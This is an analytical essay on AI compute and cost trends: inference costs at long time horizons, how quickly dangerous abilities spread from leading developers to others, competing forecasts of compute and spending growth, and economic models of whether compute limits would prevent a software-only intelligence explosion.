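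Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and where their curves flattened. He took this as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, a model will first manage a week-long task well before anyone can afford to use it for such tasks, and that delay will grow.

Ord lists several weaknesses in the evidence. The chart covers few models, and some curves jump at the end because the model answered only at the last moment. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an older model, so the reasoning models' true costs could be several times lower. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows the same general pattern, but with a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest.

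He also plotted cost against horizon rather than release date, although his conclusion is about change over time. His examples don't clearly show a rise in hourly cost. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was just as cheap at its sweet spot. GPT-5 was newer than o3 and did 45-minute tasks for a third of o3's lowest hourly cost. The chart is only weak evidence that each new generation costs more per hour, though it is good evidence that pushing one model to its limit is expensive.

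Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord looked only at models that were among the best when they came out, and so missed how quickly other models match them at lower cost. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, or 5-fold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

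Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate these savings, because small distilled models do especially well on them and tend to be less reliable elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to handle long, varied tasks.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord is concerned with the price at which an ability first appears and Epoch AI with how fast that price then falls. The wait between the first success and an affordable one depends on both. If a task at first costs ten times what a buyer would pay, the wait is a year if the price falls 10-fold each year and about 17 months if it falls 5-fold. If the task at first costs a hundred times what a buyer would pay, both waits double. So if each new ability starts at a higher multiple of the human price than the one before, as Ord fears, the waits will lengthen even if every existing ability gets cheaper as fast as Epoch AI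 expects.

### Who gets a dangerous ability, and when

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of the falling cost of training a model to a given level of ability. The access effect is that more people can train such a model. The performance effect is that any given investment produces a better model. The same improvements cause both effects, so when a university can train what only the largest company could train three years earlier, the company can train something stronger. They conclude that the largest spenders will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous ability, and that others will reach it later.

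The gap between them can serve as warning time, in which governments and developers prepare for the ability to spread. If the leader spends *R* times as much as a follower, and the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then

gap in years = log *R* ÷ log *g*

The table applies this to a leader that spends $1 billion on training and a follower that spends $1 million. The last column assumes compute gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, so *g* is 1.4 times the saving in compute.

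| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Gap if the price of compute is constant | Gap if compute gets 1.4 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

Measuring in dollars instead of operations shortens the gap in every row, but the gap depends far more on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. An official who planned around the 3-fold estimate might expect nearly five years of warning but get only two. The calculation also assumes that the follower benefits from every improvement. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers now publish few of their methods, which would lengthen the gap.

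Rising budgets also lengthen the gap between leader and follower. If the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, while the follower's stays the same, each year's new abilities will take longer to spread than the previous year's. The gap grows by about ten months a year with a 3-fold saving in compute, and by about five months with a 16-fold saving.

But many people who want to misuse a model won't train one. They can rent access to a leading model, whose developer can watch for misuse and block it, or download an open one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the leading models. That is shorter than every gap in the table, because whoever downloads the model doesn't pay for its training. Stealing a leading model could reduce the gap to almost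 nothing. Small models do especially well on benchmarks, so the gap may be longer for long and difficult tasks, which may include the most dangerous ones.

Some dangerous abilities may also not need a large budget. Pilz and colleagues point out that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They warn that similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Watching the largest spenders would give no warning of such abilities.

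The high cost of running a model delays some dangers more than others. Mass fraud needs many cheap attempts, so an expensive model makes it unprofitable. Breaking into one important network may take only a single success. If an attempt costs $50,000 and works half the time, a success costs $100,000 on average, which a government or a large criminal group can easily afford. The high price keeps poorer attackers from using this ability for a year or two, but it doesn't delay the first serious attack by anyone who can pay and has access to the model.

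Evaluators can also miss an ability by spending too little. On Ord's figures, an evaluator who stopped at about $10 a task would have found that GPT-5 could handle 45-minute tasks, while one who spent $240 would have found that it could handle two-hour tasks. An attacker with a large budget could then use the model for tasks it had seemed unable to do in testing. Spending more on tests gives earlier warning, because it shows what cheaper models will probably be able to do in a year or two. But Gundlach and colleagues report that evaluation costs already strain small academic groups, and that running some models on the software benchmark costs thousands of dollars.

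Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers will use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. A high running cost makes this harder, because a defender usually has to protect many systems while an attacker needs a way into only one. If checking one program costs $50,000, checking a thousand costs $50 million. If the price fell 10-fold each year, the same work would cost $500,000 two years later, but many more attackers could then afford to search for the same flaws. Defenders therefore benefit from their head start only if someone pays for the checks while they are still expensive. Even paying early may not be enough against biological threats, because a stronger model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker model helped to design.

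## Forecasting when the growth of AI will slow

How soon a more dangerous model arrives depends partly on how long the leading developers can keep multiplying their compute. A forecaster can extend the past growth of compute, or assume a limit on what anyone would spend and work out when continuing the trend would cost more. Since 2018, people have applied both methods to the same history and reached very different conclusions.

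### The 2018 trend and its cost

*AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 OpenAI post better known as "AI and Compute", showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Better chips explained some of this, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies could also move chips from inference to training. OpenAI concluded that work on safety and malicious use had to start at once, because even a reasonable chance of such rapid gains justified it.

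At constant prices, a cost of $5 million that grows tenfold a year reaches the $1 trillion limit in 5.3 years, so a single run would have used up the world's hardware budget by late 2023.

Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made a fuller version of this calculation two months after OpenAI's post. The price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, far too slowly to offset tenfold growth every year, so he estimated that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would pass $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would pass $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, in five to six. If special hardware made compute another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. (Carey's footnotes contain a slip in the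 growth rate, but correcting it brings the dates forward by less than half a year.)

Carey also considered how much compute the trend would reach before the money ran out. A middling estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years was about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the trend would pass within 3.5 years. So the growth could be close to its end and still provide enough compute to match a human adult, given an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. However, estimates of the compute needed differed by a factor of more than 100 billion, so they are little help in predicting when the trend would reach that point.

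Ben Garfinkel drew a gloomier conclusion in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. He argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, then each unit of it had achieved less than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. He expected progress to slow fairly soon and to disappoint when it did. He noted that people in other fields usually treat fast-rising research inputs as bad news.

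*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply to both, objected that Garfinkel's first step assumes we know how capable current systems are. If we are unsure, learning that they used more compute than we thought could mean that they are more capable than we thought, rather than that their algorithms are worse. A commenter added that companies would build more chip factories if buyers had enough money, so the supply of compute could grow faster than it had in the past.

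Training compute did stop growing tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts its growth at four- to fivefold a year, a doubling every five or six months. Had the 2018 trend continued, the largest run by mid-2025 would have used about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP and cost around $11 trillion at H100 prices. Grok 4, one of the largest runs of that year, used roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth as much, if its chips ran at 35% of their peak speed.

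Carey was therefore right that the trend was unaffordable, but it ended long before anyone spent $20 billion on a run. He had presented his dates as upper bounds, which is all a spending ceiling can provide. Garfinkel was also right that the trend was unsustainable, but his expectation of disappointing progress has held up much less well. METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, when compute was already growing more slowly than in OpenAI's chart.

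### A trend that would have cost more than the American economy

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a January 2022 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the same argument with later data. It estimated what the largest training runs would cost at Google's public cloud rates if their compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. On that trend, a run at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. The cost would have passed $13.25 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, by May 2023, and American GDP in June 2026.

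Falling prices made little difference. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the last date moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The shifts were small because even a doubling every two years is only 1.4-fold growth a year, while the trend was 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser also doubted that prices would fall much. Nvidia's newest chip offered only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor, and demand was already pushing some chips to two or three times their retail price.

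They predicted that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already. It had probably started to break by 2020, when GPT-3 was released. On the trend line, the largest model at that time would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), but GPT-3 used about 3,600. GPT-4 appeared two months before the trend in training costs was due to pass the cost of finding the Higgs boson, but renting the chips for its final training run would have cost about $80 million.

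The CSET forecast was correct about the rate, but its policy advice has held up less well. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend more on algorithms and talent, and advised governments against simply outspending rivals on computing power. But growth slowed while remaining exponential, and training costs still rose about 3.5-fold a year. A ceiling on spending can rule out one growth rate without showing that compute will stop mattering.

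### Separate paths for money, prices and algorithms

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made three separate forecasts rather than using a single trend line. ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.) Cotra forecast how much developers would spend on the largest training run, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute required. She could change one forecast without changing the others.

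In her central case, the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP, which would happen in the early 2040s. Operations per dollar would double every two and a half years, so after 2025 the compute in the largest run would grow about 1.9-fold a year. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years.

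Cotra's spending forecast for 2025 was good, given that GPT-3 had probably cost only about $5 million when she was writing. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, $490 million, is about half her figure. Her growth rates look too low so far. According to Epoch AI, compute spending is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, while she assumed 1.4-fold for the largest run. The comparison is loose because the company totals include inference. Researchers also later measured a 3-fold yearly saving from better algorithms in language models, more than twice the rate she assumed. Her central estimate for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

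### One history, three forecasts

Training compute has been growing 5-fold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold, while a dollar of chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. At 5-fold a year, a tenfold rise in compute takes 1.4 years. If spending on a run stopped growing and only price-performance improved, it would take 5.8 years.

The figures in the table are all calculated from a run that cost $500 million in mid-2025, using Carey's two ceilings on cost. Compute grows 5-fold a year until the cost of a run reaches the ceiling, and 1.49-fold a year afterwards.

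| Most that anyone will spend on a run | Ceiling reached | Compute by mid-2028 | By mid-2030 | By mid-2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | never | 125× | 3,100× | 9.8 million× |
| $200 billion | early 2030 | 125× | 2,400× | 18,000× |
| $20 billion | mid-2028 | 120× | 260× | 1,900× |

Until 2028 the forecasts are practically the same, so data from the next year or two can't show which is right. By 2035 the highest is about 5,000 times the lowest.

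The unit also affects how plausible an extrapolation sounds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Two million chips sounds manageable, since it is only about nine times as many as SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 has, but $200 billion is as much as Carey thought the American government could spend on one experiment.

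Ability need not slow as much as compute, because algorithms keep improving. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 3-fold each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year while spending is rising and 4.5-fold a year once spending levels off. A tenfold gain in effective compute then takes 0.9 years before the slowdown and 1.5 years after it. In this example, the growth of physical compute slows by a factor of four, and the growth of effective compute by less than two. This assumes that researchers keep finding better algorithms just as fast with less compute for experiments than the old trend would have given them.

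### If algorithms slow down too

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made the opposite assumption and forecast METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and the growth of algorithmic efficiency depends on the growth of compute for experiments. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, then

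growth in horizon = *ε* × (1 + *r*) × growth in research compute

where growth is the yearly change in the logarithm. Here *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1%, and *r* is the percentage by which algorithms improve when experimental compute rises 1%. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that *ε* × (1 + *r*) is constant. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of horizons.

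They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models to test whether *ε* is constant. Models within each family are trained in nearly the same way and differ mainly in compute, so if *ε* is constant, plotting the horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should produce a straight line. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% when they corrected for Llama's larger models having too little training text for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

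The evidence is thin because it comes from two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizon for most of the points from benchmark scores instead of measuring it. The line also levels off slightly at the top. More importantly, the test holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence about *r*, which determines how much algorithmic progress slows along with compute.

The forecast depends on whether algorithmic progress slows when the growth of compute does. By their own estimate, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. With compute growing 5-fold a year, the horizon doubles about every 6 months, close to what METR measured. If the growth of compute falls to 1.49-fold a year but algorithms keep improving at the old rate, the horizon doubles every 11 months. If algorithms slow in proportion, it doubles every 26 months.

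Whitfill and colleagues also tried including researchers as an input to algorithmic progress. In that version, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, assuming the number of staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. But they left out the possibility that AI systems take over the research and keep improving algorithms without more compute, a choice they acknowledge is contestable.

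Their forecast starts from OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as the press reported them in 2025, and assumes that the FLOP a dollar buys will keep growing at the 2018–2025 rate. OpenAI's compute would then grow on its old trend until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI system that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The delays are greater for longer tasks and higher reliability, because more of the progress towards distant milestones has to happen after compute growth slows.

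The delays are even longer if *ε* falls as compute grows, which the levelling off might indicate. For example, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

The price of compute matters much more after such a slowdown than before it. While spending grows 3.5-fold a year, raising the yearly gain in price-performance from 1.3-fold to 1.49-fold speeds up the horizon's growth by only 9% in this model. If spending grows just 1.2-fold a year, the same change speeds it up by 31%. An error in converting dollars to FLOP is therefore most harmful in the years the forecast is meant to describe. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and a company's plans for 2030 spending can easily change.

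### Why building takes longer at larger scale

A developer with unlimited money would still have to wait for buildings, power and chips. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long the wait is at different sizes of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
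| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

One analysis concluded that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for results. Investors facing uncertain returns will probably want to see what one round of spending earns before they fund the next, so a longer wait also delays every later round. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the total would reach $1 trillion around 2030, or around 2035 with the adjustment for longer waits.

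Growth of 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold rise on a log scale. If each tenfold rise adds a year, each round takes four months longer than the one before, and the extra waits add up to about five years over the five rounds needed to reach $1 trillion. Elsewhere in the article, Edelman and Ho mention eight months per tenfold rise, with four as a plausible alternative. Those figures would move the date to about 2034 or 2032.

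The slowdown had not appeared by 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025, so its spending was growing faster than before. This suggests that investors will commit to a new round before the last one has paid off, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the longest waits come with investments larger than any developer has yet made. Developers can also build faster under pressure. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical.

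Delays in building also affect the total stock of compute before they affect training runs. Final training runs have used only 10–23% of research compute at the developers for which Epoch has figures. A developer that raised this share to 50% could make its largest run two to five times bigger without new chips, equivalent to six months to a year of growth at the current rate.

### Who will lend the money

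Financing has been easier than the older forecasts assumed. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, with $34.5 billion for Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Lenders agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Epoch concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading developers.

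But much of the lending depends on support from stronger companies. Broadcom promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support to the data centres. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supported. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, partly because they would be repaid last.

The larger companies also face limits. In June 2026, Epoch found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If that continues, further growth will depend on lenders and shareholders, who could withdraw their support after one bad year. Total capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP. Carey and Cotra set their limits at 1% of GDP for a single project.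 The industry as a whole has passed that share, but any one run still costs far less.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Leading developers' compute can also grow faster than the supply of chips, because other companies still use most chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. That was 10–15% of the compute in operation worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%, and the five leading developers probably had less than half. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain, because they also use their chips for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so it may have had more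 than OpenAI.

OpenAI's compute was growing about 4-fold a year and the world's about 3-fold. In Epoch's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute would, at those rates, have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the world's compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, the two companies would reach 80% in just over three years, unless their own growth also slowed.

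Chip sales are still rising very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about a tenth of all the AI compute that the industry had sold by the end of 2025. But once the leaders have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. To keep the total growing 4-fold a year, buyers would have to raise their spending about 2.7-fold a year, even if price-performance keeps improving at its current rate. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch considers such growth possible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

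If capital expenditure levelled off, compute would still grow for years. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled, yearly spending then stays flat, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. If no chips were retired, the stock would double in the first year, then grow 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. It would be ten times as large after just over four years. The compute used in a single training run with a fixed budget would take longer to grow tenfold, 5.8 years, because flat yearly spending keeps adding chips to those already installed, while a run's budget does not accumulate. A forecaster therefore has to say whether a ceiling applies to the cost of a training run or to yearly purchases.

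### Forecasting from chips and from revenue

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used a compute forecast based mainly on physical supply. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how fast factories could expand memory production and chip packaging, and how fast chips would improve. He expected chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.35-fold, so the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. He expected the leading developer's share of that stock to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

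About a third of the leader's growth in this forecast comes from taking a larger share, which can't continue indefinitely. Dean also expected that after 2027 a shortage of factory capacity would cut growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, annual production of compute would then grow only 1.7-fold a year.

The first results came in above his forecast:

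| | Forecast in April 2025 | Later estimate or report |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold |
| OpenAI's share, end of 2025 | about 7.5% (calculated) | 10–15% |
| Yearly spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion |
| Leading developer's annualised revenue | $50 billion by the end of 2026 | $65 billion by the end of July 2026 |

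The physical forecast was closest for the quantity it modelled in most detail, the world's stock of chips. It was further out on spending and revenue, which depend on what customers and investors decide. (The definitions of spending may differ somewhat.)

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the AI Futures Project has since proposed a model that relates developers' revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. Revenue is an attractive basis for forecasts because it shows how useful customers find AI and pays for more compute. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026.

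Carey's $20 billion limit looks low now because he tied it to the research budgets of 2018. In a forecast based on revenue, the limit on spending changes as revenue does. If a developer spends a constant share of its revenue on compute and its revenue triples every year, its compute can grow about 4.5-fold a year at the current rate of improvement in price-performance, which is almost as fast as the present trend. If revenue growth fell to 25% a year, which is typical of a mature technology company, its compute could grow only 1.9-fold a year.

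Revenue can't triple every year for long either. You and Bye calculate that, at that rate, the two companies' revenue would equal the whole world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast. Either growth will slow before then or AI will have transformed the economy, and each further year of tripling makes the second more likely.

But revenue is in some ways a poor measure of ability. It depends on prices and accounting, and it can keep rising after models stop improving, as more customers adopt them. You and Bye note that the recent jump may be a one-off effect of coding agents becoming good enough to use, much as ChatGPT caused a jump in 2023. Revenue also leaves out a developer's internal use of its models. In Dean's forecast for 2027, the leading company uses only about a fifth of its compute to serve customers and far more for automated research and training data.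 A forecaster watching revenue could therefore miss the automation that the newer model is meant to predict.

### Time for safety work

Suppose a research team wants its safety methods ready before anyone trains a model with 1,000 times the compute of a large 2025 run. On the direct trend, it has 4.3 years from mid-2025. A $200 billion ceiling doesn't change this, because the run comes before the ceiling takes effect. A $20 billion ceiling extends the time to 8.4 years, but the team would be unwise to count on it when investors have already paid for much larger building plans. A hundredfold rise takes 2.9 years in every case, so none of these limits allows more time to prepare methods that have to work on the models of 2028.

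The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues gives extra time mainly for protections against reliable agents. Their slowdown delays a one-month time horizon by seven years at 80% reliability and by four years at 50%. A company that hands month-long projects to an AI system needs it to succeed most of the time, so the 80% horizon applies. The 50% horizon is more relevant to attacks, because an attacker may need only one success in several attempts. Both dates assume that the horizon starts out doubling every seven months, as it did in 2019–2025, so they would be earlier if calculated from a faster recent rate.

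Slower growth among the leading developers would also change who can keep up with them. *On AI and Compute* describes a period when hardware is sufficient for human-level AI and developers are waiting for better algorithms. During that period, falling prices slowly let more groups compete, and the remaining breakthroughs are in software, which is harder for outsiders to monitor. Today the leaders' rising budgets lengthen the time before others can afford to copy them. If those budgets stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving, the strongest systems would arrive later, but the delay before new abilities spread would stop growing.

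## Judging whether automated AI research would be held back by compute

The forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker left out the possibility that AI systems take over AI research. If that happened, each improvement in algorithms would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. Progress might then accelerate without any new chips, a scenario called a software-only intelligence explosion.

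The safety concern is that this would leave little time to respond. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute on a fixed stock of chips would rise a hundredfold in 4.2 years. If algorithmic progress were ten times as fast, the same rise would take five months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that sudden jumps in ability would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place.

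The main objection is that researchers need both ideas and the compute to run experiments. A million automated researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people use now might spend most of their time waiting for compute. But they might also need far less compute for each discovery, because they could design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

### How far labour can replace experiments

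The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with a production function in which σ is constant:

research effort = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Compute here means compute for experiments, labour includes human and automated researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with both inputs weighted equally.

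| σ | 4 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3× | 30× | 266× |
| 1 | 2× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

When σ is below 1, compute caps research effort. At 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double it.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, this cap determines whether an explosion is possible. Progress depends on research effort raised to a power λ and on the existing quality of algorithms raised to a power φ. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find. With σ above 1, growth still becomes explosive if φ + λ is greater than 1, because better algorithms also supply more automated researchers. With σ below 1, growth becomes explosive only if φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

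### Reading the elasticity from prices

Nobody has yet run a laboratory with a hundred times the usual labour, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies responded as compute got cheaper. A company that minimises the cost of its research will choose

ln(compute ÷ labour) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Suppose wages stay the same and compute falls to a quarter of its old price. A company with σ = 2 will use 16 times as much compute per researcher, and one with σ = 0.5 will use twice as much. If each company began by spending equally on the two inputs, compute's share of the budget will rise to 80% in the first and fall to 33% in the second. Both use more operations, so operations alone don't show whether σ is above 1. The change in spending does.

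Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They took headcounts from PitchBook, which included staff outside research. They took wages from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and three of OpenAI's, and from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. To estimate the price of compute, they divided the hourly cloud rent of the chips each company was probably using by the FLOP those chips could perform in an hour.

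The research compute series is the weakest. Its figure for each company in each year is a third of the total estimated training compute of the company's models for that year. The fraction comes from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. The series therefore applies a ratio of dollars from one company in one year to counts of operations for every company in every year.

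They then estimated σ in two ways. The baseline measures research compute in operations. The alternative measures it in frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. If training runs grow tenfold, the same research compute is enough for a tenth as many full-scale experiments. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

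| Data used | Operations | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

In the baseline, which measures compute in operations, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so limited compute need not prevent an intelligence explosion. In the alternative, which measures compute in frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. The results differ because the price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a frontier experiment rose.

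Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the baseline and the alternative. If the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The alternative, however, depends more heavily on the assumed one-third ratio. With research compute fixed at a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate near zero then means only that headcount hardly changed with relative prices after Whitfill and Wu accounted for training compute.

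If σ were truly zero, experiments would also have to grow in step with staff, unless small experiments became more informative. In the data, experiments stayed constant while headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year. The idea that larger models need larger experiments is reasonable, but this estimate is weak evidence for it.

### Errors in the price and in the division of spending

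As with growth rates, a constant error in the compute price does not affect the estimate of σ, but an error that grows over time does. Suppose compute per researcher rises 100-fold while compute appears to get 10 times cheaper relative to wages, which gives an estimated σ of 2. The true σ is 1.35 if compute actually got 30 times cheaper, and 2.9 if it got only 5 times cheaper.

In Whitfill and Wu's own check, calculating compute prices differently lowers the baseline estimate of σ to 0.89. They call the result qualitatively similar, but the estimate is now below 1 rather than above it, though only by about one standard error. DeepMind is a particular problem because it supplies 11 of the 27 observations and Google gets its own chips for much less than a cloud customer pays. If Google's cost advantage grew over the period, cloud rental prices would understate how fast DeepMind's compute got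 cheaper, and the estimate of σ would be too high.

The one-third ratio may be far off. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That ratio of 9 to 1 is 27 times as high as 1 to 3, though the sources may define research differently.

If the ratio rose from 1:3 to 9:1 over the period in the example above, compute per researcher would have risen 2,700-fold and σ would be 3.4. If the ratio fell by the same factor, σ would be 0.6. The frontier-experiments estimate is even more sensitive to the ratio, because a change in the ratio would also change the number of experiments.

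Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest a trial in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Using AI agents as the labour would make the trial cheaper. Laboratories could also run a survey, which would be cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

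### Is progress already feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ and ask instead how strong the feedback is now. In their model, acceleration sustains itself without more compute or human labour if

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of algorithms on ability > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, which puts the return at about 1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency is estimated to add 0.065 points to an AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability. On these figures, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

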